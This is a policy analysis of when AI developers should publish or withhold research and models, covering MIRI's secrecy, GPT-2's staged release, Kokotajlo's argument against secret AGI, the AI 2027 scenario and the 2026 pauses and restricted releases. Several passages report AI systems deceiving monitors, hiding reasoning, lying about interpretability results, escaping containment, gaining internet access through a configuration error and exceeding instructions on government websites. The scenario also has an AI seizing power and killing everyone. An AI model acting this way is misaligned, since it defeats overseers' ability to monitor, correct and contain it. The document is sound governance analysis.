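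*The Unilateralist's Curse* gives several replies to the objection that people who defied their group have often done good. People may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. If the group decides by vote, the voters might include those whom the decision affects, and the American public might well have backed Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. And if scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, the curse may have done some good by offsetting that, but this is no reason to expect the same in a field that rewards being first. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the curse does not automatically apply to every decision-maker. A group that allows for the curse is less exposed to it than one that trusts its first estimate.

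For AI, the objection is strongest when an employee wants to warn the public and colleagues think the danger is small. A mistaken warning usually does less damage than mistakenly releasing a method or model, because others can dispute the warning, but nobody can withdraw the method. The employee therefore needs less agreement from colleagues to warn of a danger than to publish how to produce it. But a warning can do harm too, because it draws attention to what a discovery makes possible. The German physicists who told their government about fission in 1939 drew attention to it in this way.

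### MIRI keeps its research private

MIRI is an unusually clear example of a research group that chose secrecy. In November 2018, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

MIRI's researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about how an AI could pursue a goal, and they couldn't predict what else their ideas might lead to. They thought an idea might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that a user knows how large the error can be. Interval arithmetic doesn't make any computation faster, and a safety idea like that would be worth sharing with everyone. Or an idea might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph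 by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. MIRI thought it might take years to learn which kind of idea it had found.

The researchers also noticed they were avoiding certain thoughts because they might have to worry about publishing them. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get useful criticism, but thought faster progress would make up for this.

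In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was also still closed by default, although MIRI had published some of it.

In the online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee said the research push was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee thought much better of MIRI's work on the foundations of agency, much of which it had published. By then MIRI was known for policy research and a popular book, which are useful only if people read them. Its policy of withholding results therefore probably affects much less of its work than it did in 2018.

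MIRI's case shows how hard such a policy is to assess. Nobody outside could tell whether MIRI had withheld a dangerous idea or had none worth withholding, and other researchers could learn little from the failed attempts. Secrecy did not necessarily cause the failure, since ambitious research often fails in public too.

### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI tried a more limited kind of withholding with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. When it announced the model on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, it published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but kept back the full model, the training code and most of the data. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. According to its later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI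 feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or produce abusive posts automatically.

OpenAI then released larger versions, with more parameters (also called weights), one at a time. Its partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions.

| Release, 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
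| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the small rise in how credible people found the model's text, from 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10, as one reason for releasing the full model. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse so far. But a team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's program for detecting the model's text caught about 95% of it, which OpenAI considered too little to rely on.

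By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. None had yet released a full-size model, and some had adopted staged releases of their own. Then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, built a full-size version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and put the weights online before OpenAI released its own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2* put the cost of training at about $50,000 of rented computing power and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets.

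One of these groups was enough to end the wait, as expected under the unilateralist's curse. But the students didn't think they were making a mistake. They argued that a delay protects people only if the model is hard to copy, and that they had shown it wasn't. They also thought defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

They also had to rebuild OpenAI's unpublished dataset, and released their version as OpenWebText. By withholding its data, OpenAI had created demand for a public substitute. *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (Brown University, 2023) reports that OpenWebText was downloaded about 1.2 million times in February 2023, when it was the most popular of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face.

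MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing up its claims. When OpenAI released the full model on November 5, The Next Web recalled the warnings in an article titled *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). If a developer withholds a model that turns out to be fairly harmless, people may take its next warning less seriously.

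OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers nine months to study the model, but nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm, and the model may have been too weak to cause much. OpenAI acknowledged that determined people can replicate a model that hasn't been released.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that staged release still had supporters after the experiment, but also describes how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, so that it could release the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days. Serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so a developer that delays release to allow for it also has to protect the weights.

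### Closed methods and open weights

When Bostrom wrote his analysis, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. In 2026, the leading American companies reveal much more about what their models can do than about how they make them. OpenAI published its perplexity data but not the research behind the improvement. Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence and then removed most of the informative parts from the public report.

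Bostrom's analysis would support something close to this near the critical stage, when openness about methods does the most harm. But companies also hide their methods to protect their profits, so secrecy alone is poor evidence that a company is being careful.

Withholding a model achieves less because other developers publish their weights. Suppose an American company plans to keep a dangerous model private for a year. If a Chinese developer matches it after seven months, about the average gap, and puts the weights online, the last five months of secrecy protect nobody. The first seven months can still be valuable if defenders use them. A company that withholds a model should therefore treat withholding as a delay of uncertain length and decide at the start what it wants others to finish in that time.

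Publishing a model's weights makes mistakes harder to correct. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use, improve its safeguards or shut it off, but it can't do any of this with copies that other people hold. Middlebury's work on GPT-2 showed that people can retrain a copy for purposes the developer never wanted. Open weights also help more teams get close to the most advanced developers, and in most of the race models, more competitors mean more danger.

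The case for open weights is mainly about power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun as saying that closed systems that control what everyone reads and sees are more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from open ones. DeepSeek's Liu makes a similar case.

Whether developers should publish or withhold depends largely on the worst harm one user could do with the model. If others can repair that harm, wide access spreads power while keeping the harm tolerable. If one user could cause an irreversible disaster, it isn't enough for most developers to be careful, because a single release gives everyone the model.

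### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Nearly everyone agrees that developers should share what they learn about safety, but they disagree about publishing results that also help people build stronger models or get around defences. OpenAI released its detector for GPT-2 text to help researchers, and admitted that people could use it to write text that escapes detection. The team behind Grover, another 2019 text generator, found that its detector performed worse on the remaining articles after the team removed those it could recognise.

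Bostrom would share safety techniques unless they reveal too much about something else, whereas MIRI would withhold an idea until someone had a good reason to release it. The two rules conflict whenever nobody can tell what an idea might lead to, which MIRI says is normal in basic research.

MIRI's case for secrecy depended partly on how far away AGI was. In 2018 it reasoned that if AGI was already close, new theoretical ideas would have little chance to influence how companies built it, so publishing them would be less dangerous. By that reasoning, the case for secrecy is weaker in 2026. But automated research strengthens the case by shortening the time between an idea and its use. An insight that human teams would have needed five years to turn into a better training method may now be put to use much sooner.

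The same problem now applies to measurements made for safety. Governments and rival companies need evidence like METR's to agree on a pace of development, but Anthropic withheld much of it because it could also help others go faster. If outsiders need to check such evidence, showing it to a few of them in confidence is less likely to speed up others than publishing it, but the company still chooses who sees it.

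*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests having a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they reported something embarrassing.

### What a researcher with a risky result can do

Suppose a researcher at company A finds a cheap change to training that makes ordinary models far better at breaking into computer networks. The analyses and cases above support roughly the following procedure.

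1. Divide the result into its parts. Here they are the fact that such models are possible, the training method, the improved model's weights, and the flaws and defences found along the way.

2. For each part, work out who would gain from it and could not easily get it otherwise. The method would help groups that can train models but haven't had the idea. The weights would help many more people, including those with little skill or money.

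3. Find out what defenders could do, and how long it would take. Software makers can fix particular flaws in weeks, so they should hear about those first and in private. If no defence exists, publication has much less to offer.

4. Leave out the argument that someone else will publish soon, unless there is good evidence for it, and choose the rule that the whole field should follow.

5. Estimate how many other groups may have the same result. If it is safe to contact them, compare reasons and try to agree on a common decision. If not, ask for much stronger evidence of a benefit than would be enough if nobody else had the result.

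6. Give the decision to people who don't profit from either answer, such as a release board, and include some who would suffer if it went wrong.

7. Start with the smallest release that gives defenders what they need, and prefer steps that can be reversed. The company can offer a hosted model to a few testers before a larger group, and publish weights last, if at all. It should set a date to review whatever it holds back, since a rival may find the same thing.

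8. If the others decide to ignore a serious danger, the researcher can still warn regulators or the public that it exists without explaining the method.

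## Keeping a new model secret while using it inside the company

Suppose company A builds a model that doubles the speed of its research, uses it only in-house, and tells nobody for six months. By the time the news comes out, A has done a year's work at its old pace on the model's successors. Withholding the model keeps it away from criminals but doesn't slow A down. Meanwhile, outsiders judge A by a system it has long since surpassed.

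### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that companies would probably keep AGI secret while using it internally. He guessed that 3 to 9 months typically passed between a frontier capability first existing and its developer announcing it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer while the system automated their research, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and a government shutdown. Automated research would also need fewer people, which would make the secret easier to keep.

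Kokotajlo thinks the company would still tell the White House, because the president might stop the project if he first heard of it from a whistleblower. If the company's leaders had already won him over by asking for help against Chinese spies, he would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each could leak the secret.

That would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the newest AI was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials to decide which of their warnings to act on. They would have to judge, for example, whether a well-behaved system was only pretending. They might also have to choose whether to spend time and money rebuilding it so that people could monitor its thoughts, even if that made it less powerful. Kokotajlo expects them to be biased, because they would want to believe they hadn't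 been taking huge risks.

Some alignment failures are easy to find, but in others the AI tries to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem. Once an AI is more capable than its supervisors and has wide access to the company's computers, one hidden failure could be catastrophic, and Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce several. He therefore thinks the most likely outcome of secret development is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

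If the company did get alignment right, a tiny group of people would have unprecedented power. They could order the AI to help them take over the government. They might also give in to smaller temptations, such as asking it how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions. Better alignment techniques would not remove this danger and could make it worse, because an AI that reliably obeys its owners is more useful for seizing power.

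### From secrecy to partial openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race more intense and let someone who cut corners on safety win. By 2025 he thought that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever the leader announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spying, just as the Soviet Union learned of the American bomb project while Congress knew little about it. He had also stopped believing that the world would be safe if well-meaning people reached AGI first, since they would be tempted to abuse their power too.

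He still doesn't want companies to publish the weights of their most capable models, because terrorists could use them. Instead, Kokotajlo proposes that:

- company leaders promise in public not to build AGI in secret;
- a company whose models reach a set score on certain benchmarks publishes its best internal results from then on;
- at least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model in use inside the company, so that they can look for flaws and do alignment research;
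- the company publishes a safety case (a written argument that it is not endangering people), keeps it up to date, and lets employees criticise it in public without approval.

He estimates that this would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and checking the safety cases. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear more objections first. They would also find it harder to seize power if society knew what their AI could do.

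### The costs of openness

Kokotajlo changed his mind largely on the grounds that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. That is doubtful, because in 2026 OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and Anthropic postponed a large training run. Companies can therefore slow down somewhat, and news of a rival's breakthrough could make them less willing to do so.

An announcement can also bring in governments, as the French fission papers did in 1939. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kokotajlo's essay expects the US government to seize control of any AGI project it takes seriously, or to subvert whatever democratic process the developers set up. The commenter adds that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity, so power would end up with some small group either way. But this objection applies at least as strongly to telling only the White House, which Kokotajlo expects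 companies to do if nothing changes.

Wide access has its own risks. If one in every 1,000 outside researchers were willing to misuse a model or sell access to it, a group of 10,000 would include ten such people. Even without the weights, they could copy some of the model's abilities through distillation.

Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm. He argues that foreign spies will already know most of it, and that a safety case doesn't help anyone build AI faster. This is a good reason to publish safety cases, but a weaker reason to give thousands of people access to the model. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his overall argument and is even less sure of his specific proposals.

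### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and four co-authors had already described secret development in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By spring 2027, its best model, Agent-3, is doing much of the company's research, and OpenBrain has no plans to release it. The president and his advisers get a briefing, but Britain's AI safety institute is told nothing. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the institute before deployment, but it takes this to mean only external deployment. China still has a spy inside the company. OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will become whistleblowers.

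The safety team can't establish what Agent-3's goals are. As training goes on, the team sees fewer cases of fabricated data, so the model has become either more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check what the model does in one. By June, OpenBrain is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month. In July it releases a cheaper, weaker version, which outside evaluators have had for only a week.

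Later that year, researchers discover that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them about the results of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. They think it lied because the finished research could expose its real goals. Someone leaks the discovery, and the public is outraged. The company's leaders and senior defence officials have to decide whether to continue or return to a less capable model. The evidence against the AI is frightening but inconclusive, and China is only a few months behind. The leaders and officials would also lose much of their own power by slowing down.

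*AI 2027* then has two endings. In one, development continues, and the AI does so well in tests that the government uses it throughout the military. The AI cites the race with China to argue for even wider use. It helps the United States build robots quickly, and when there are enough of them, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

If they slow down, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to an AI design whose reasoning people can read, which lets them catch misalignment as it emerges. Eventually they build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. The committee uses its power largely for good and strikes a deal with China's weaker, misaligned AI.

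AI 2027 is not evidence that secrecy leads to disaster, because it assumes the AI's goals and how much warning people get. It is more useful for showing how much the good ending depends on luck. Someone leaked the discovery in time, even though OpenBrain had tried to get rid of potential whistleblowers. The committee could also have kept all the power for itself.

OpenBrain can risk stopping because it is well ahead of its American competitors. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project gave it two rivals only one month behind, since by then several companies were competing for the lead. Rivals that close would soon match a secret model, but they would also leave its developer far less time to investigate a warning.

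### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 but did not keep it secret. The company explained in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that it made this decision because of the large increase in capabilities. A system card, or model card, describes a model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this one was 244 pages long and was the first that Anthropic had published without putting the model on sale.

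*Project Glasswing* describes how Anthropic gave organisations that look after important software access to its model, so that they could find and repair flaws in that software before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that restricting access sounded necessary to him.

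By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added partners because it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders needed to hurry. It still limited access to partners because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to stop customers from misusing such a model.

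Finding flaws had become easy, and the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need the most advanced tools.

The blog Tech Trenches reports in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. If Anthropic had the model in February, it announced Mythos about two months later. That is slightly less than Kokotajlo's range, though one model can't confirm or refute his estimate.

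Project Glasswing also did little to address Kokotajlo's main concern. He wants thousands of people to examine the model itself, but the partners used Mythos to examine their own software.

### Models that stay inside

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily, along with the released Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the unreleased model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

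Model 2 shows that a developer can get much of the benefit of a new model without releasing it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. That may not be sinister, since a company has little reason to sell every experiment. Anthropic was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because improvements in the models' abilities no longer showed up in its most concrete tests. The public knew about Model 2 only because Anthropic publishes risk reports.

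Outside reviewers have fewer sources of useful evidence about a model when only the company's employees can use it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could supplement Anthropic's February report with evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

Companies can also release a model while restricting its most dangerous abilities. When OpenAI announced the release of its Astra model in September, it limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This works only if ordinary users can't get around the safeguards.

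Anthropic decided in the autumn that its safeguards weren't good enough for its next models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. The pause did not affect models already on sale.

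Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting employees' use of it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic also has an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Both measures restrict use inside the company, which a pause in public releases does not. Outsiders can't see how much employees are using a model, though they can notice when a promised product fails to appear.

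Amodei favours giving the government power to stop models, and that power would cover this stage too. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei also wants the law to require companies to assess the risks before training a frontier model or deploying it internally.

### The dispute over internal-only models

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about the same problem in November. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been hard, sometimes impossible, to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the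 people monitoring them.

Some people in the debate wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use. The companies could then sell narrower products for science, mathematics or business. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training and included how its own staff used models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

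The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models the sources described. But the Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's reply, because the agents that broke out were running unreleased models. Researchers quoted in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also warned that internal testing and use are risky.

Keeping a model inside the company protects best against misuse by customers. It protects much less against an AI that escapes its developer's control, since employees may give the AI more access to important systems than any customer would. It also leaves the company as the only one with the strongest AI, which increases the danger that Kokotajlo fears most after misalignment. Internal-only use therefore makes sense as a temporary measure while the company strengthens its safeguards. If it became permanent, the public would lose access to the best models while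 the companies went on using them to build better ones.

### Employees as a check on secrecy

When a company hides a model, its employees may be the only people who can warn anyone else. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. The post drew more than 115 million views within days. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his first shares, so he no longer had a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

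In a TIME interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said he left Anthropic because he had concluded that AI was speeding up and that the companies did not have it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. He did not reveal a secret model. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he didn't think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time, but expected competition to push even a careful company into taking greater risks.

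Coxon's warning carried more weight because people who still worked at Anthropic supported it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was right (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). An earlier round of warnings came in February, around the time OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). The employees' open letter on pacing followed in July. By November several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and Coxon spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

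Outsiders can learn from such warnings that informed people are worried, but the warnings contain little they can check. An employee who described a particular model or a failed test would help a regulator far more, but would also run a greater risk of being fired or sued. Employees can also have a financial reason to stay quiet. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, and OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public.

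Legal protection covers only some of the employees' concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and must make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously.

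This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it doesn't cover posts on social media. The danger must also be "specific and substantial". Coxon's public warning about competition would probably not have qualified. The same act requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries give the state some knowledge of unreleased models, but they are exempt from public records requests.

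The EU's general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance when there is imminent danger to the public interest. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers, including security failures that could let foreigners steal a model. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

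People already count on employees to expose broken promises. In the LessWrong discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether anyone could tell if the pause was real, and another expected someone to blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing ahead.

Whether that expectation is safe depends on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows of a hidden danger has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 300 people know, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will report it. If only 30 know, the chance falls to 45%. Automated research makes it more likely that few people will know, and a company that removes potential whistleblowers, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, also lowers the chance that any of those who remain will report the danger.

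## What one company achieves by slowing down alone

A company that is ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead to work more safely. Daniel Kokotajlo recently asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead the first company to fully automate its AI research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up to be more careful. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answers were about three months and a third of that, or about one month of extra caution. A show of hands is weak evidence, but many of these people would be doing the work themselves.

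### A lead as a budget

In the simplest case, company A is 12 weeks ahead of company B and stops all its research for six weeks. B carries on as before, so A still has a six-week lead when it resumes. If A stopped for more than 12 weeks, B would pass it.

This assumes that B still works at the speed it had when the lead was 12 weeks. People usually measure a lead by how long the follower took to match one of the leader's earlier models. A 12-week lead then means 12 weeks of work at the follower's old pace, and a follower that has since doubled its speed can do that work in six weeks.

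Let L be the lead in weeks of work at the old pace, and t the length of the slowdown in weeks. Let a and b be the speeds of A and B during the slowdown, where 1 is the old pace. Then

lead left = L + (a − b) × t

| What happens during the six weeks | a | b | Lead left (weeks of work at the old pace) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stops and B works at the old pace | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| A continues half its research and B works at the old pace | 0.5 | 1 | 9 |
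| A stops and B works twice as fast as before | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both have doubled their speed, but A continues only half its research | 1 | 2 | 6 |

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes the last two rows realistic, but METR studied only one company. If only the leader has sped up, it loses much less by pausing. A's lead still falls to six weeks, but once A resumes, it gains a week of work on B every week and recovers its 12-week lead in six weeks.

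A therefore needs to know B's speed, even though A can barely measure its own. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say exactly how much.

A company can also lose its lead suddenly through theft. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, worries that slowing down in the middle of rapid self-improvement would have serious downsides. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a good chance that a powerful system would leak or be stolen while its developer was delaying deployment. The techniques for building it could also leak or be stolen. A company with poor security may therefore have no time to slow down, however far ahead its test scores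 put it.

In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano favors slowing down now because companies need better security, governance and risk management before they can slow down later, when it matters most. On this view, a company should give up part of its lead early to protect the rest.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the newest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own framework. Smaller training runs continued while the largest stayed on hold. According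 to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. It announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to need more pauses as AI developed. Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after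 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI also stopped running the models, so its researchers lost the models' help for those 11 days. A complete stop of that length would use up about an eighth of a 12-week lead, or a quarter if the rival had doubled its speed.

On September 28 OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A company that shelves a release loses sales, but its research need not slow down.

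On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He also announced the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* notes that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for the whole industry, and interprets the difference as a sign of investor pressure.

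Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his explanation). On a simple calculation, a six-week delay would use up half of a 12-week lead. But Anthropic delayed one training run and continued its other research, so its position is closer to the second row of the table than to the first, and perhaps better than either.

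### How much time these measures buy

Forecasters have tried to calculate the delay with a takeoff model, which simulates AI speeding up the research that improves AI. At each step, the AI a company uses affects how fast its research goes, and that research produces better AI for the next step. Forecasters run the simulation with and without a pause and compare when it reaches some milestone.

Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if a company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest takeoff model to calculate the effect on when superintelligence arrives, meaning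 AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

| Wait before each new model helps with research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
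| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | – |

Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days. The table shows the lower end of that range for 60 days and the upper end for 90.

The 14-day wait can achieve so much more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new frontier model and interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. The six-week delay happens once and affects one stage of development. Researchers keep looking for better methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

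Each wait delays research by less than its full length because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the previous one does. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose seven days. These losses add up, since a delay in using one model also delays work on the next.

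A rough formula captures the cumulative effect. Suppose that the speed of research depends on the AI in use, and would grow at a steady exponential rate r₀ if every model went to work at once. With a wait of w days, research always relies on AI that is w days old, so growth slows to a rate r that satisfies

r = r₀ × e^(−rw)

If the speed of research would otherwise double every three months, a 14-day wait lowers the growth rate by about 9%. Progress that would have taken a year then takes about 37 days longer. A 60-day wait adds about 142 days. These results are close to Gould and Bostock's figures partly by luck, because the 14-day wait would add only 19 days if speed doubled every six months.

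The formula also shows why the delay grows from left to right in the table. A wait slows growth by a certain proportion, so it delays a distant milestone by more than a near one. If superintelligence were six months away instead of a year, the same 14-day wait would delay it by about 18 days instead of 37. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not by much. If AI research is automated that soon, the wait will have few models left to delay.

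Gould and Bostock's results and Lifland's come from the same family of models, so their close agreement adds little confidence. Lifland describes the figures as the middle of wide distributions. His group also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. A company could get around a rule that covered only major new models by improving its current one in small steps.

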